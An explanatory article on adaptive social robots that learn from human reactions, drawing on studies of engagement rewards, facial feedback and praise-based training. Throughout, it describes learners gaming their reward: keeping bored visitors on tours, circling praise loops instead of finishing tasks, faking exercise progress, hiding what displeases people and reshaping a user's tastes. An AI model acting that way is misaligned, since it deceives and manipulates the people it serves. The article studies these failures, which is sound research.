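# Robots that learn to shape the human feedback they are trained on

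## How a robot learns from people, and how the feedback can go wrong

An adaptive robot keeps changing its behaviour after deployment by learning from the people it deals with. Most of the research concerns social robots, which have a body and follow ordinary social rules when they interact with people. Examples include tutors for children, guides in shopping malls and companions for older people. These robots mostly learn by trial and error. The robot does something, a person reacts, and software turns the reaction into a score that makes the robot more or less likely to do the same thing again.

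Learning of this kind lets a robot fit itself to a person in a way that a fixed script can't. It also opens a gap between the score and the person. The score can climb because the robot has become more useful, but it can also climb because the robot has hit on something that makes people smile and does nothing else for them. "Feedback shaping" means robot behaviour that raises the feedback by any route other than serving the person better. (Older papers use "shaping" for something different, a human training a machine.)

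Much of the worry comes from a comparison with recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post for a user and learns from clicks and viewing time. Critics argue that these systems can favour what keeps people watching over what is good for them, and may even change what people want. A home robot that learns from smiles and conversation time would create a similar feedback loop. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (Huang, Doğan and Gunes, 2026) proposes building recommender techniques into social robots, while listing filter bubbles (a narrowing of what a user sees) among the known harms.

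Suppose a companion robot lives with an older man. In each session it either leads him through balance exercises or entertains him with jokes, songs and quizzes, and it learns from his reactions which to choose. Robot exercise coaches already exist in research. *Older Adults' Preferences for Feedback Cadence from an Exercise Coach Robot* (2026) describes an online study in which people aged 60 and over watched videos of one, and it calls exercise extremely important for their physical, mental and emotional well-being. But exercise takes effort and its benefits come slowly, while a good joke makes him laugh right away.

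### Once round the loop

The robot's policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. "If someone is asleep in the room, clean the kitchen first" could be part of a robot vacuum's policy. The companion robot's policy might start out as choosing between exercises and entertainment with equal probability.

The person then reacts with explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is given on purpose to teach or judge the robot, and includes praise, ratings and corrections. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) describes an experiment in which people trained Sony's robot dog AIBO by stroking it for good behaviour and tapping it for bad. Implicit feedback consists of signals the person doesn't intend as teaching, such as smiles, gaze, laughter and time spent. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from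 Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of scowling at a robot vacuum.

According to Akalin and Loutfi's survey, people who train a robot give less feedback as they get bored or tired, and they give more praise than blame. Reactions that people don't intend as lessons take no effort to give, but they are hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They also tested how much can be learned from faces. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi collect passengers and hit obstacles, with their own pay tied to the taxi's earnings. Six of the researchers then watched recordings of the faces beside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank three types of object by how much each was worth. Five of the six did better than chance on average, but only one did so by a statistically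 significant margin. A neural network that the team trained on the recordings could also extract some information about the objects' worth, but the signal in the faces is faint.

The reaction then becomes a reward, a number the robot is trained to increase. The companion robot might get 1 for a session in which the man laughs and 0 for a session in which he doesn't. Whoever decides what earns the 1 has to use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what matters, because no sensor measures wellbeing directly. For example, an empty plate is a decent proxy for a good dinner, but it becomes unreliable if the diner can feed the food to a dog.

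Engagement, a popular proxy, is how much attention and interaction a person gives, measured by time, gaze, replies or returns. The companion robot might count the minutes the man spends facing it. Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, define engagement slightly differently, as a person's willingness to keep interacting, but their robot still had to estimate it from outward cues such as head direction, body direction and distance. They warn that a person busy with another task may look away from a robot and still be willing to interact with it.

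Finally the number changes the policy, and the loop starts again.

### The loop on a real robot

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) ran the whole cycle in a Japanese shopping mall for *What you reward is what you learn*, with more than 1,400 public encounters over 12 days. Their robot, a 28-centimetre humanoid called Sota, stood beside the floor map and gave directions. It had six speaking styles to choose from: slow, normal or fast speech, each in a concise or a detailed version.

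The robot chooses a style using a method called Thompson sampling. For each style, the software keeps two counts, α for successes and β for failures. Before a conversation, it draws a random guess at each style's success rate from a Beta distribution, a spread of plausible rates that averages α/(α + β) and gets narrower as trials accumulate. The robot uses the style with the highest guess. Afterwards, the software adds 1 to that style's α if the conversation succeeded, or 1 to its β if it failed. If both counts start at 1 and a style succeeds in three of its first five conversations, the counts become 4 and 3, and the average guess is 4/7, or about 0.57. Over time, the robot favours the styles that succeed most often, but it still occasionally tries those whose success rates are uncertain.

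Song and colleagues ran the same rule with three different definitions of success. One was a visitor's rating of at least 6 out of 7, a high bar that they chose because ratings in their earlier field studies had leaned positive. Another was whether the conversation closed with a farewell or thanks, and another was whether it ran to at least two exchanges, their proxy for engagement. (Three of the researchers judged closure and exchanges over a live camera feed and pressed a button, so the robot was not sensing those signals for itself.)

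The robot learned to talk differently under each definition of the reward. Ratings favoured normal speed, closure favoured normal speed and concise answers, and the engagement proxy favoured two rather odd styles, slow and concise or fast and detailed. The fast, detailed style never produced a proper goodbye in 8 conversations under the closure reward, yet it succeeded in 70 of 117 under the engagement reward. Eight conversations is a small sample, partly because the rule soon stops trying styles that seem to fail, but the contrast is still striking given that the robot and its job were the same.

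The engagement proxy rewarded the robot only if a visitor responded to its greeting and then spoke again after it answered. This reward could not distinguish interested visitors from confused ones. Someone who got clear directions and left without speaking again counted as a failure, while someone who had to ask "sorry, which way?" counted as a success. Song and colleagues suggest that slow speech may have worked by prompting clarifying questions.

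The mall robot's rule values only the conversation it is in. Other learning methods look further ahead, and the discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how far. It is a number from 0 to 1 that fixes how much a learner values later reward against immediate reward. The learner tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Take a robot vacuum that can start work while its owner is on the phone. It earns a scolding now and thanks for the clean floor ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the delayed thanks count for about 35% of what immediate thanks would (0.9¹⁰). With γ = 0.5 they count for about a tenth of one per cent, and with γ = 0 for nothing at all. A learner with γ at or near 0 is a myopic learner.

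If the older man enjoys being steadier on his feet, his reactions will show it weeks after the exercises that helped him, so a myopic companion robot would tend to pick the jokes. Taking a longer view could lead the robot to choose the exercises, but this is risky because it would also get credit for any change in the man that makes him easier to please later.

### Four ways the feedback can rise

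Suppose the man's reactions score higher after two months than in the first week. The increase could have four quite different causes.

The robot may be serving him better. It has learned to offer exercises in the morning, when he is rested, and to save the quizzes for the evening. He is steadier and in better spirits, so he smiles more. Of the four possibilities, this is the only one the designer wants. Exercise changes him too, but he would be better off for it even if the robot's camera were switched off.

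The robot may instead only appear to serve the man better, because he can judge only what he notices. If it counts half-finished repetitions as full ones and congratulates him warmly, he may believe the exercises are going well and rate them highly even though his balance hasn't improved. Any reward based on a person's judgement depends on how helpful the robot seems to that person. A robot can most easily seem helpful without being so when the person has no way to check.

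A robot can also prompt feedback directly, through charm, timing or calls for attention. It might ask for a rating just after a punchline, or call the man's name whenever he looks away. The law professor Ryan Calo, in *House Robots Are Coming—and They Will Be Dangerously Cute*, warns of a new generation of home robots designed to charm their way into families. His warning concerns design more than learning. Big eyes and soft fur may well improve the man's reactions to everything the robot does, but if they help exercises and jokes equally, they don't change which one gets the better reaction. Charm matters for learning when the robot can use it with some activities and not others.

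Robots can also learn to call for attention. In one study covered by Akalin and Loutfi's survey, a robot named ARIO learned how to interrupt a person who was reading. It could shake its head, wave an arm, approach, move around, make a sound or call the person's name, and its reward depended on how much attention it got. After two hours it had settled on a different strategy for each user.

However, pestering people does not always make them more engaged. Hriscu and colleagues had 32 people prepare a tray for a patient in a mock hospital storeroom, once with a robot that mostly waited and once with a robot that followed them around, kept prompting them, and asked them to look at it while they were talking. Participants rated the insistent robot as clearly more intrusive (2.88 against 1.91 on a five-point scale), but their engagement scores barely differed (3.64 against 3.57), and they spoke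 to it somewhat less often. The researchers wrote both behaviours by hand, so the experiment can't show what a robot would have learned to do. But it suggests that a robot with a decent measure of engagement would not automatically learn to nag.

The last possibility is that the robot has changed the person, so that the same behaviour gets better feedback even though the robot has not improved. After weeks of jokes, the man expects them. Exercises have started to feel like an interruption, and an entertainment session that got a polite smile in the first week now gets a real laugh. This requires repeated contact, which a companion robot has every day but the mall robot hardly had, since its visitors came and went. Song and colleagues note that simple methods like theirs do not model a robot's influence on what happens next. Even so, the counts would shift with the man's tastes.

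The robot doesn't need to intend anything for feedback shaping to happen by any of these routes. The mall robot learned only six pairs of counts, and nothing in them represents a visitor, flattery, or a plan to get more attention. Its rule repeats whatever tended to come before a success, and it adds 1 whether the success came from good directions or muddled ones. A more elaborate learner might well contain a model of the man and how he responds, but feedback shaping does not depend on it.

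### When and where the learning happens

Whether any of this can happen in a particular home depends on how the robot uses its experience. Some robots learn on the device, from one household. The Next Web's *The man who put a Roomba in every home* describes the Familiar, a plush four-legged robot that runs its AI on the device and adapts to its owner's daily habits. Colin Angle, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, showed a prototype in May 2026. But a robot can adapt to habits without having a score to raise, for example by only remembering when the man has lunch. Huang and colleagues distinguish robots that feed a user's details and history into a language model from robots that learn by trial and error from the user's immediate reactions.

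Other robots learn as a fleet. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a cycle in which robots collect data as they work, the data are used to update one shared policy, and the robots then receive the new policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) did this with training fleets of up to 96 robots. Both papers concern physical tasks, not companionship. But if a company pooled data from companion robots in the same way, one man's laughter would slightly change the policy in every other home. Tricks that work on most people would spread across the fleet, and the quirks of a single household would mostly be averaged out.

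Many robots do not learn after they are sold. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* that most humanoid systems still run on a policy that their makers trained beforehand and then froze. Such a robot is not adaptive, although it may retain what it learned from people's reactions during training. It can still look adaptive because it responds to people. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a fast loop, in which a robot responds within milliseconds or seconds under an unchanged policy, from a slow loop, in which experience changes the policy over hours or months. A robot that laughs back when the man laughs may be using only the fast loop, with the same policy it had when it left the factory.

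## Robots rewarded for smiles, gaze and attention

A robot that learns from smiles first has to detect them. A camera or microphone records the person, and a classifier (software that sorts its input into categories, such as smiling or not smiling) estimates how the person is reacting. A formula then turns that estimate into the reward the robot learns from. Small choices in these steps, especially in the formula, can change what the robot does.

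### From a camera to a changed policy

Ritschel, Baur and André (2017), in *Adapting a Robot's Linguistic Style Based on Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built all of these steps into a robot that talks about characters from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It can describe them as an introvert or an extravert would. The most extraverted setting produces long descriptions with phrases such as "isn't she?" and "buddy", while the most introverted produces brief ones, sometimes with a stutter. The robot is meant to find, without asking, which style keeps a particular listener engaged.

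A Kinect, Microsoft's depth-sensing camera, tracks the listener's posture and gestures. Leaning forward raises the estimate of engagement, and looking away or crossing the arms lowers it. A Bayesian network, which combines several uncertain clues into one probability, updates the estimate every 200 milliseconds. The software averages the estimates from the last five seconds, so a brief glance away has little effect.

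The reward is the change in engagement over one description:

r = Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁

Here Eₜ₋₁ is the estimate just before the robot starts a description and Eₜ is the estimate when it stops. If engagement rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3, and if it falls, the reward is negative. Scoring the change helps with listeners who have naturally inexpressive faces, because it compares each person with themselves.

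The learning algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the immediate and later reward each action will bring in each situation. A situation is the listener's engagement level plus the robot's current style. The robot can become one step more or less extraverted, or stay as it is. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but a fifth of the time it explores by picking at random.

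In simulation, the robot usually found the style that a listener liked, and it adjusted when the listener's taste changed abruptly. It made more mistakes when the readings were noisy. Ritschel and colleagues then built a live prototype, but they report no user study with it, so nobody knows whether real listeners enjoyed the stories more or remembered more of them.

The simulation also shows how easily a formula can misfire. The robot received a reward of 0.5 whenever engagement stayed level, for preventing a drop. But engagement also stays level when it is already at the bottom of the scale and can't fall any further. By that rule, a thoroughly bored listener could earn the robot as much as a thoroughly absorbed one. (The live prototype uses finer-grained scores, so exact ties would be rare.)

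Changing one number in the reward formula can greatly change a robot's behavior. *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a robot that earned a reward of 1 for each successful handshake. The researchers trained five versions, each with a different penalty for a failed attempt. With no penalty, the robot always tried to shake hands. With a penalty of 1, it became reluctant to try, which the researchers called rude. A penalty of 0.1 gave the best results on the test data.

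### A museum guide that held on to its visitors

The longest-running example here is Lindsey, a robot guide in an archaeology gallery in Lincoln, England. In *Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022), Lindsey learned from real visitors for eight weeks. It had previously followed a fixed script, and in an earlier analysis visitors had completed only about 18% of its tours. The learning version could visit the exhibits in any order and decide whether to give extra detail, which the scripted version had left to the visitor.

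A neural network scored engagement from the robot's camera about once a second. The software averaged those scores over each action, sorted the average into low, medium or high, and drew the reward as follows:

- r ~ U(0, 1/3) if engagement was low
- r ~ U(1/3, 2/3) if engagement was medium
- r ~ U(2/3, 1) if engagement was high

U(a, b) means a random number between a and b, with every value equally likely, so the average rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The robot gets some reward even when a visitor is bored, so the formula favours longer tours, as Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge. It can even favour a long dull tour over a short gripping one. A complete five-stop tour takes at least 11 actions before the goodbye: an introduction, then a walk and a description for each stop. Over 11 actions, a visitor who looks bored throughout would yield an average total of about 1.8 (11 × 1/6), while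 one who is enthralled for two actions and then leaves would yield only about 1.7 (2 × 5/6).

Under the new policy, visitors saw 22.8% more stops on average, and the tour completion rate rose by about 30%. When the researchers brought back the old script for two weeks, both figures returned to their earlier levels, which is good evidence that the new policy caused the increases.

But detected engagement, the robot's learning signal, was lower during the learning phase than before or after it. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made engagement harder to detect. That would explain the recovery under the old script only if fewer visitors were wearing masks by then. Alternatively, the new policy may have kept less interested visitors on the tour who would otherwise have left. They would add to the total reward but lower the average engagement. The study measured how long people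 stayed, but not what they learned about the exhibits or how much they enjoyed them.

### Whether anything else improved

Tutoring robots allow a better test because a child's vocabulary can be checked separately from the child's smiles. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (2016), Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues placed a robot in preschool classrooms for two months, where 34 children played a language game with it. Software estimated each child's engagement and valence (how positive or negative the child seemed) from facial expressions, and the reward was a weighted sum of the two. The robot's policy could take into account whether the child's last answer was right, but right answers earned the robot no reward.

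Gordon and colleagues found that valence, a measure of mood, rose more among children whose robot personalised its behaviour than among children whose robot didn't. The children also learned new words over the sessions, but the reported benefit of personalisation was in mood, so the study doesn't show that rewarding a robot for happy faces helps children learn more words.

A later tutor had better results. In *A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) tested a storytelling robot with 67 children aged four to six over three months. They found that children with the personalised robot were more engaged, and learned and retained more of the target words, than children whose robot followed a fixed curriculum or who had no robot. But the robot chose stories to suit each child's language progress as well as their engagement. The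 result is encouraging for robots that pursue both, but it is weak evidence about robots that pursue engagement alone.

Other robot tutors have been less successful. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Gunes and Churamani, 2023) cites an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which a robot taught children about prime numbers. The children showed no significant learning when the robot added social and adaptive behaviour to its teaching.

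For some jobs, a pleasant manner is a large part of what people want. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* reports an experiment in which 21 people each tried several versions of a robot waiter. One version learned from their facial expressions and another from what they said. For comparison, a third kept its pre-trained policy and a fourth acted at random. Participants found both learning versions more enjoyable and sociable than the other two, and thought the robot positioned itself more appropriately. They rated the version that learned from speech best at understanding and adapting to people. Gunes and Churamani, whose group ran the experiment, conclude that facial reactions alone are not enough for a robot with a task to do.

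Ritschel and colleagues describe 2008 work by Mitsunaga and colleagues, whose robot, Robovie-II, also learned how far to stand from each person and adjusted its eye contact, speed and timing to them. It detected small signs of discomfort in how much people moved and how long they gazed at it, and learned to reduce those signs. This seems a safer target than smiles, because the robot has no more reward to earn once a person shows no discomfort, whereas a robot rewarded for smiles can always earn more by getting another.

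More recent work has tried signals other than the face. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned to move objects around obstacles, using a reward decoded from a person's brain signals. The arm clearly outperformed one with only a sparse reward and did about as well as one with a detailed reward. Task performance gives an independent check on the signal, but a simulated arm has few ways to influence the person. The 2026 mall robot learned from real people, but researchers did the classifier's job.

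A robot can also skip the face and measure what people do. Ritschel, Seiderer and colleagues (2018), in *Drink-O-Mender*, built a robot that tries to talk people into choosing drinks with fewer calories. It used the following reward:

r = 1 − (kcal / kcal_max) × (q / q_max)

The first fraction compares the chosen drink's calories with those of the most calorific drink on offer, and the second is how full the cup is. A full cup of the most calorific drink earns 0, and half a cup of it earns 0.5. The robot served 78 people at a public event, and charming them raised its reward only if they also changed what or how much they drank. But this formula also has a loophole, because the robot gets the highest possible reward, 1, when someone drinks nothing.

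### Where the pipeline breaks

The largest test of faces as a teaching signal took place in an Amsterdam science museum. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) recruited 561 visitors to train a character in a version of the video game Super Mario, and 498 of them provided usable data. The character learned through TAMER, a method that builds a model of the trainer's feedback. Visitors pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad while a camera filmed them. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from two seconds of video, which key a person had pressed.

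The network was right 66% of the time for visitors who only used the keys, where guessing would get about 50%. Accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers asked visitors to use facial expressions as well, and to 78% when visitors were also competing with friends or family. The visitors in these last two groups were exaggerating their expressions, which made them closer to explicit feedback. The network did worst on spontaneous expressions, which are what a home robot would mostly see.

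Li and colleagues also replayed the recorded games with the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In the most expressive group, the character reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 with error-free positive and negative feedback. In the other groups, it did only slightly better than with random feedback. Because the games were recordings, the test couldn't show whether a learner would have found ways to make people smile more.

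Random errors of this kind mostly slow learning down. If the classifier misreads a fraction e of reactions, regardless of what the robot has just done, the difference in average reward between a good action and a bad one is multiplied by 1 − 2e. At 66% accuracy, only about a third of the difference is left. The robot can still detect it, but needs roughly ten times as many trials (1/0.32² ≈ 10).

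Errors that depend on the activity are worse. Gunes and Churamani describe how standard facial-expression models labelled people as surprised or unhappy when they were concentrating on office-like tasks. A companion robot with this flaw could misjudge the older man during his balance exercises. Suppose he enjoys 80% of exercise sessions and 70% of joke sessions, but the camera mistakes effort for displeasure in a third of the exercise sessions he enjoys. Exercise would then appear to succeed only 53% of the time, so the robot would learn to tell jokes, and more data would make it more confident in that wrong choice.

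His age would add to the problem. According to Gunes and Churamani, most facial datasets contain young and middle-aged adults, and models trained on them work less well for older people and children. A robot can adapt to one person's face over time. In a study with 20 people, a robot wellbeing coach that did this got better ratings for likeability and for understanding how participants felt, but those ratings don't measure whether it improved their wellbeing.

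Sometimes the sensor is in the wrong place. In another study that Gunes and Churamani describe, 30 people played a memory game while wearing a heart monitor and a muscle sensor on the arm they played with. As the game got harder, the tension showed in their other hand, which rested on their lap and had no sensor.

Even a correctly detected smile may be just polite, or meant for something else in the room. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, warns that a robot might raise its reward by continually surprising people or making them laugh nervously. The risk depends on the robot's job. Li and colleagues mention a joking robot by Weber and colleagues (2018) that learned from its audience's laughs and smiles. Laughter is close to a comedian's actual goal, so rewarding it is less risky for a joking robot than for an exercise coach.

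Finally, reactions change as the novelty wears off. If the older man laughs at everything in the first week, a robot that averages all his past reactions will favour whatever it tried first. Del Duchetto and Hanheide note that their algorithm wouldn't detect when a well-tested estimate had gone out of date. This matters less in a museum, where many visitors are meeting the robot for the first time, than in a home.

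Learning can also make a robot monotonous. Gunes and Churamani cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a robot tutor learned which supportive remarks to use while people solved logic puzzles. People solved the puzzles more efficiently with a robot that kept varying its behaviour than with one that settled on a single behaviour, and they preferred the more varied robot.

### The dispute over smiles as a goal

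People were arguing about happy faces as an objective well before most of these robots existed. In his 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very intelligent machines care about people. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build that recognition into more powerful machines as their basic source of reward, so that human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that produced it.

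Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a recogniser trained on pictures of smiling people might also give its highest score to tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. A sufficiently powerful machine could then maximise its reward by filling the universe with those pictures, even if there were no happy people.

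In a 2006 reply to a draft, Hibbard argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that this recogniser would not mistake something so obviously different for a person's smile. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that training examples don't determine how a recogniser will treat cases unlike any of them, and that a powerful machine could create such cases itself.

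Hibbard is right that a better recogniser would reject the molecular smiley faces, but the main question is whether a recogniser can stay accurate while a learner searches for its mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary faces can't settle this, because a reward maximiser isn't limited to ordinary faces. Even with a perfect smile detector and no superintelligence, a robot can still get a real smile by telling a joke in place of the exercises.

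Kingsford's proposal is close to Hibbard's, with working software. It aims to copy the social perception that humans seem to have from birth, on the theory that a baby learns social skills with the help of such built-in signals. The central formula is

r = k_F (w_F · x_F) + k_S (w_S · x_S)

where x_F lists how strongly each emotion appears in a person's face and x_S does the same for the voice. The weights w set how good or bad each emotion is, and the two k values set how much the face and voice count. A designer would presumably give happiness a positive weight and anger a negative one. The full system also gives some reward just for having a person present, which brings it close to rewarding engagement.

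Kingsford tested the formula on 437 ten-second video clips, each with a human label for how much a robot should be rewarded for causing the scene. The formula's output had a correlation of 0.491 with the labels, so it accounted for about a quarter of their variation (0.491² ≈ 0.24). It often misclassified neutral but animated people as frightened or angry. The face classifier was right 69% of the time on people it hadn't seen before, and the voice classifiers only about a third of the time. COVID restrictions prevented a test on a robot.

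So the recogniser fell far short of the better-than-human accuracy that Hibbard's reply relies on, even on clips that no learner had chosen to exploit its errors. The field has advanced since 2022, and a current classifier might do better on the same clips, but a learner could still seek out other cases that exploit the classifier's errors. Kingsford recognises this danger and suggests, as future work, training a second agent to look for behaviour that scores well but that people dislike. Kingsford also suggests that the reward might help with aligning AI systems in general.

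For cases like the balance exercises, Kingsford relies on the robot valuing later reward enough to accept some discomfort now. But the robot would have to connect a smile in March with a session in January, and Kingsford doesn't settle how well a learner could do that.

In a more modest version of the idea, which is easier to defend, a robot or other AI system would keep its ordinary task reward. People would occasionally see what it does during a natural interaction, and it would receive a large penalty if they looked displeased. The penalty alone gives the system no reason to collect smiles, but the system could still learn to avoid displeased faces by hiding whatever would displease people. Kingsford also wants the observers not to know that they are judging, so that their reactions stay natural. In a real home, that would mean using people's faces as feedback without telling them.

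## Why a robot that maximises praise may not finish its task

Separate buttons for "good" and "bad" avoid most of the trouble with reading faces, because the robot doesn't have to guess whether the older man was smiling at it. But the robot can receive every press correctly and still learn the wrong thing. People mostly use praise to mean "yes, like that", while a reward maximiser tries to collect as much of it as possible. If the robot can get more praise by repeating parts of a task than by finishing it, it may not finish.

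### From button presses to a policy

The Super Mario character in the Amsterdam museum learned through TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, break TAMER, their own method, into three steps. People react a fraction of a second late, so the software first shares out each button press among the learner's last few actions. It then fits a model, R̂(s, a), that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action a in situation s. Finally, the learner takes the action with the highest prediction:

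a = argmax R̂(s, a)

If the model predicts 0.8 for offering exercises in the morning and 0.3 for telling a joke, the companion robot offers exercises.

TAMER considers only the reward for the next action, so its discount factor γ is 0. Knox and Stone wanted to know what would happen if a learner used the same model of the trainer but planned ahead. Such a learner picks the action with the highest discounted return, which is the sum from the first section with the model's predictions in place of actual rewards:

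Q(s, a) = R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + γ²R̂(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s₀ and a₀ are the current situation and action, and the later terms follow from whatever the learner does next.

Raising γ gives later rewards more weight, but it also makes small, endless rewards very valuable. A reward of c on every step forever adds up to c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.5, the total is 0.5 at γ = 0, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the total grows without limit, so no reward for finishing, however large, can exceed it.

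### Trainers who praise too much

Endless praise is a problem only if people give more praise than blame along the way, and they usually do. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the learner was generally at its worst. In data from two of Knox and Stone's earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of them were teaching Tetris-playing programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

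The bias also shows up with a physical robot. For *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed failures, yet people gave an average of 1.71 positive presses for every negative one. When the robot had a cuter face, with bigger eyes set lower, the ratio was 2.65. The difference could easily be chance in a sample this small (p = 0.061), but it's a reason to check whether cuter robots get less honest feedback.

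### Going round in circles

A positive reward cycle is a loop of actions that brings the robot back to where it started with a net gain in praise. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit. They looked for such loops in episodic tasks, where reaching the goal ends the run and no later reward counts.

They started with models of 19 people who had taught a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it could reach the top of one. They gave each model to a new learner and varied γ. With γ = 1, all 19 learners got the worst possible score, meaning that they hadn't reached the top when time ran out after 400 steps. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 got that score. The learners were worse at driving up the hill at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but every one of them collected more predicted praise.

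Those trainers had taught a myopic learner, and they might have given different feedback to one that planned ahead. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people trained each learner live. Trainers recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each trainer got a learner with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

Success fell steadily as γ rose. With only 7 to 10 trainers per group, the results for intermediate values of γ are uncertain, but the gap between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was large (p = 0.0006). After training, the models of 35 of the 42 trainers (83.3%, although a preview in the same article gives 86.6%) contained at least one positive reward cycle, which would keep a learner with γ = 1 circling for ever.

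The trainers' feedback also changed with γ. Everyone teaching a learner with γ = 0 gave more praise than blame, while most people teaching one with γ of 0.99 or above gave more blame. One person teaching a learner with γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Within each group, the learners that never reached the water had the trainers who were most generous with praise.

The museum guide Lindsey had a similar incentive, since saying goodbye ended its rewards.

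### A loop through the garden

The maze trainers may have been careless. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people ordinarily teach in a way that creates positive reward cycles. They asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through a garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid of tiles, and the garden filled the four tiles at the bottom right. The correct route from the bottom left corner was two steps up, then two steps right.

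Each person judged 24 moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats). The researchers added up each person's scores along a six-step loop. A dog on this loop takes three correct steps towards the house, turns down into the garden, takes another step through it, and steps back onto the path where it began. Thirty-six of the 39 people gave the loop a positive total, with an average of +1.20.

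That works out at about +0.2 a step. If the dog repeats the loop for ever, the praise is worth roughly 0.2/(1 − γ). Suppose that entering the house earns 1, the most the scale allows, and ends the task. The loop is worth more when

0.2/(1 − γ) > 1, or γ > 0.8.

At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth about 20, so the trainer can't outbid it with a final treat.

The sum is rough because it spreads the praise evenly. A dog standing at the door would have to go through the garden first, so the scolding would come before the praise. If each scolding counted as −0.5 and each of the four praised steps as +0.55, the loop would still total +1.20, but it would beat entering the house only if γ were above about 0.89. Knox and Stone note that programmers who write a reward themselves rarely set γ below 0.9, so values in the normal range would still favour the loop.

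Having people judge isolated moves could exaggerate the problem, since a real trainer watches one dog improve. In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues had 37 people teach a single dog over eight simulated days. The researchers scripted its progress and made it walk the loop on the last day. This time 24 people gave the loop a net positive reward, and the average fell to +0.67. People praised correct steps less as the dog got better.

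Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, then had the dog behave perfectly for seven days before starting the loop. The average total dropped to +0.19, not distinguishable from zero. So experience with a well-behaved dog does reduce the total from the loop. But a reward maximiser that discovered the loop early would never behave perfectly for those seven days.

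Their next three experiments, each with 180 people, used dogs or a child that actually learned from the feedback. Some learners maximised reward, while others treated feedback as evidence about which actions were correct. People taught both kinds to stay on the path. But the reward maximisers often kept collecting praise there without reaching the goal, and people didn't respond by praising them less. The algorithms that were better at maximising reward tended to be harder to teach.

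People did think a dog would value praise. When asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 35 of 39 people said yes. They apparently expected the dog to want praise and to understand what it was for. A robot can lack that understanding even when its model of the praise is accurate.

### Why starting again helps

In an episodic task, finishing cuts off all future praise. Knox and Stone removed this disadvantage by making the maze a continuing task. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start, and the learner counted the rewards that followed. The route to the water became part of another loop, which could compete with the useless ones.

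Generous feedback does less harm in this version. If a trainer adds 0.2 to the reward for every step, every endless route gains the same amount, so the best route stays the best. In the episodic version, the extra 0.2 builds up for as long as the robot avoids the water.

With 107 trainers, learners with γ below 1 now did about equally well, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Planning ahead also helped when Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training. Of the 19 successfully trained learners with γ = 0.99, 9 still found the water, while none with γ below 0.9 did. The far-sighted learners had learned something about where the water was, while the others had mostly learned which steps to take.

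This worked only because the maze was so small that the learner could update its estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times per move. A home has too many possible situations for that, so a practical learner has to concentrate on those near its current one. When Knox and Stone tried such a planner in the continuing maze, the median number of steps before it first found the water rose from 70 to 250.

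They suspect praise was again responsible. The learner began by valuing every square at zero. Praise raised the value of the squares it had visited, which made unexplored squares look worse by comparison, so the learner stayed near the squares it knew. Something similar happened with the car on the hills. Turning the problem into a continuing task helped, but the car still did worse as γ rose above 0.7.

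Another experiment added a pit for the robot to avoid. Trainers succeeded if the robot reached the goal at least ten times. In the episodic version, they were more likely to succeed with the weaker planner than with the stronger one, probably because the weaker planner was worse at finding the praise loops. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical applications and left far-sighted learning as a research problem.

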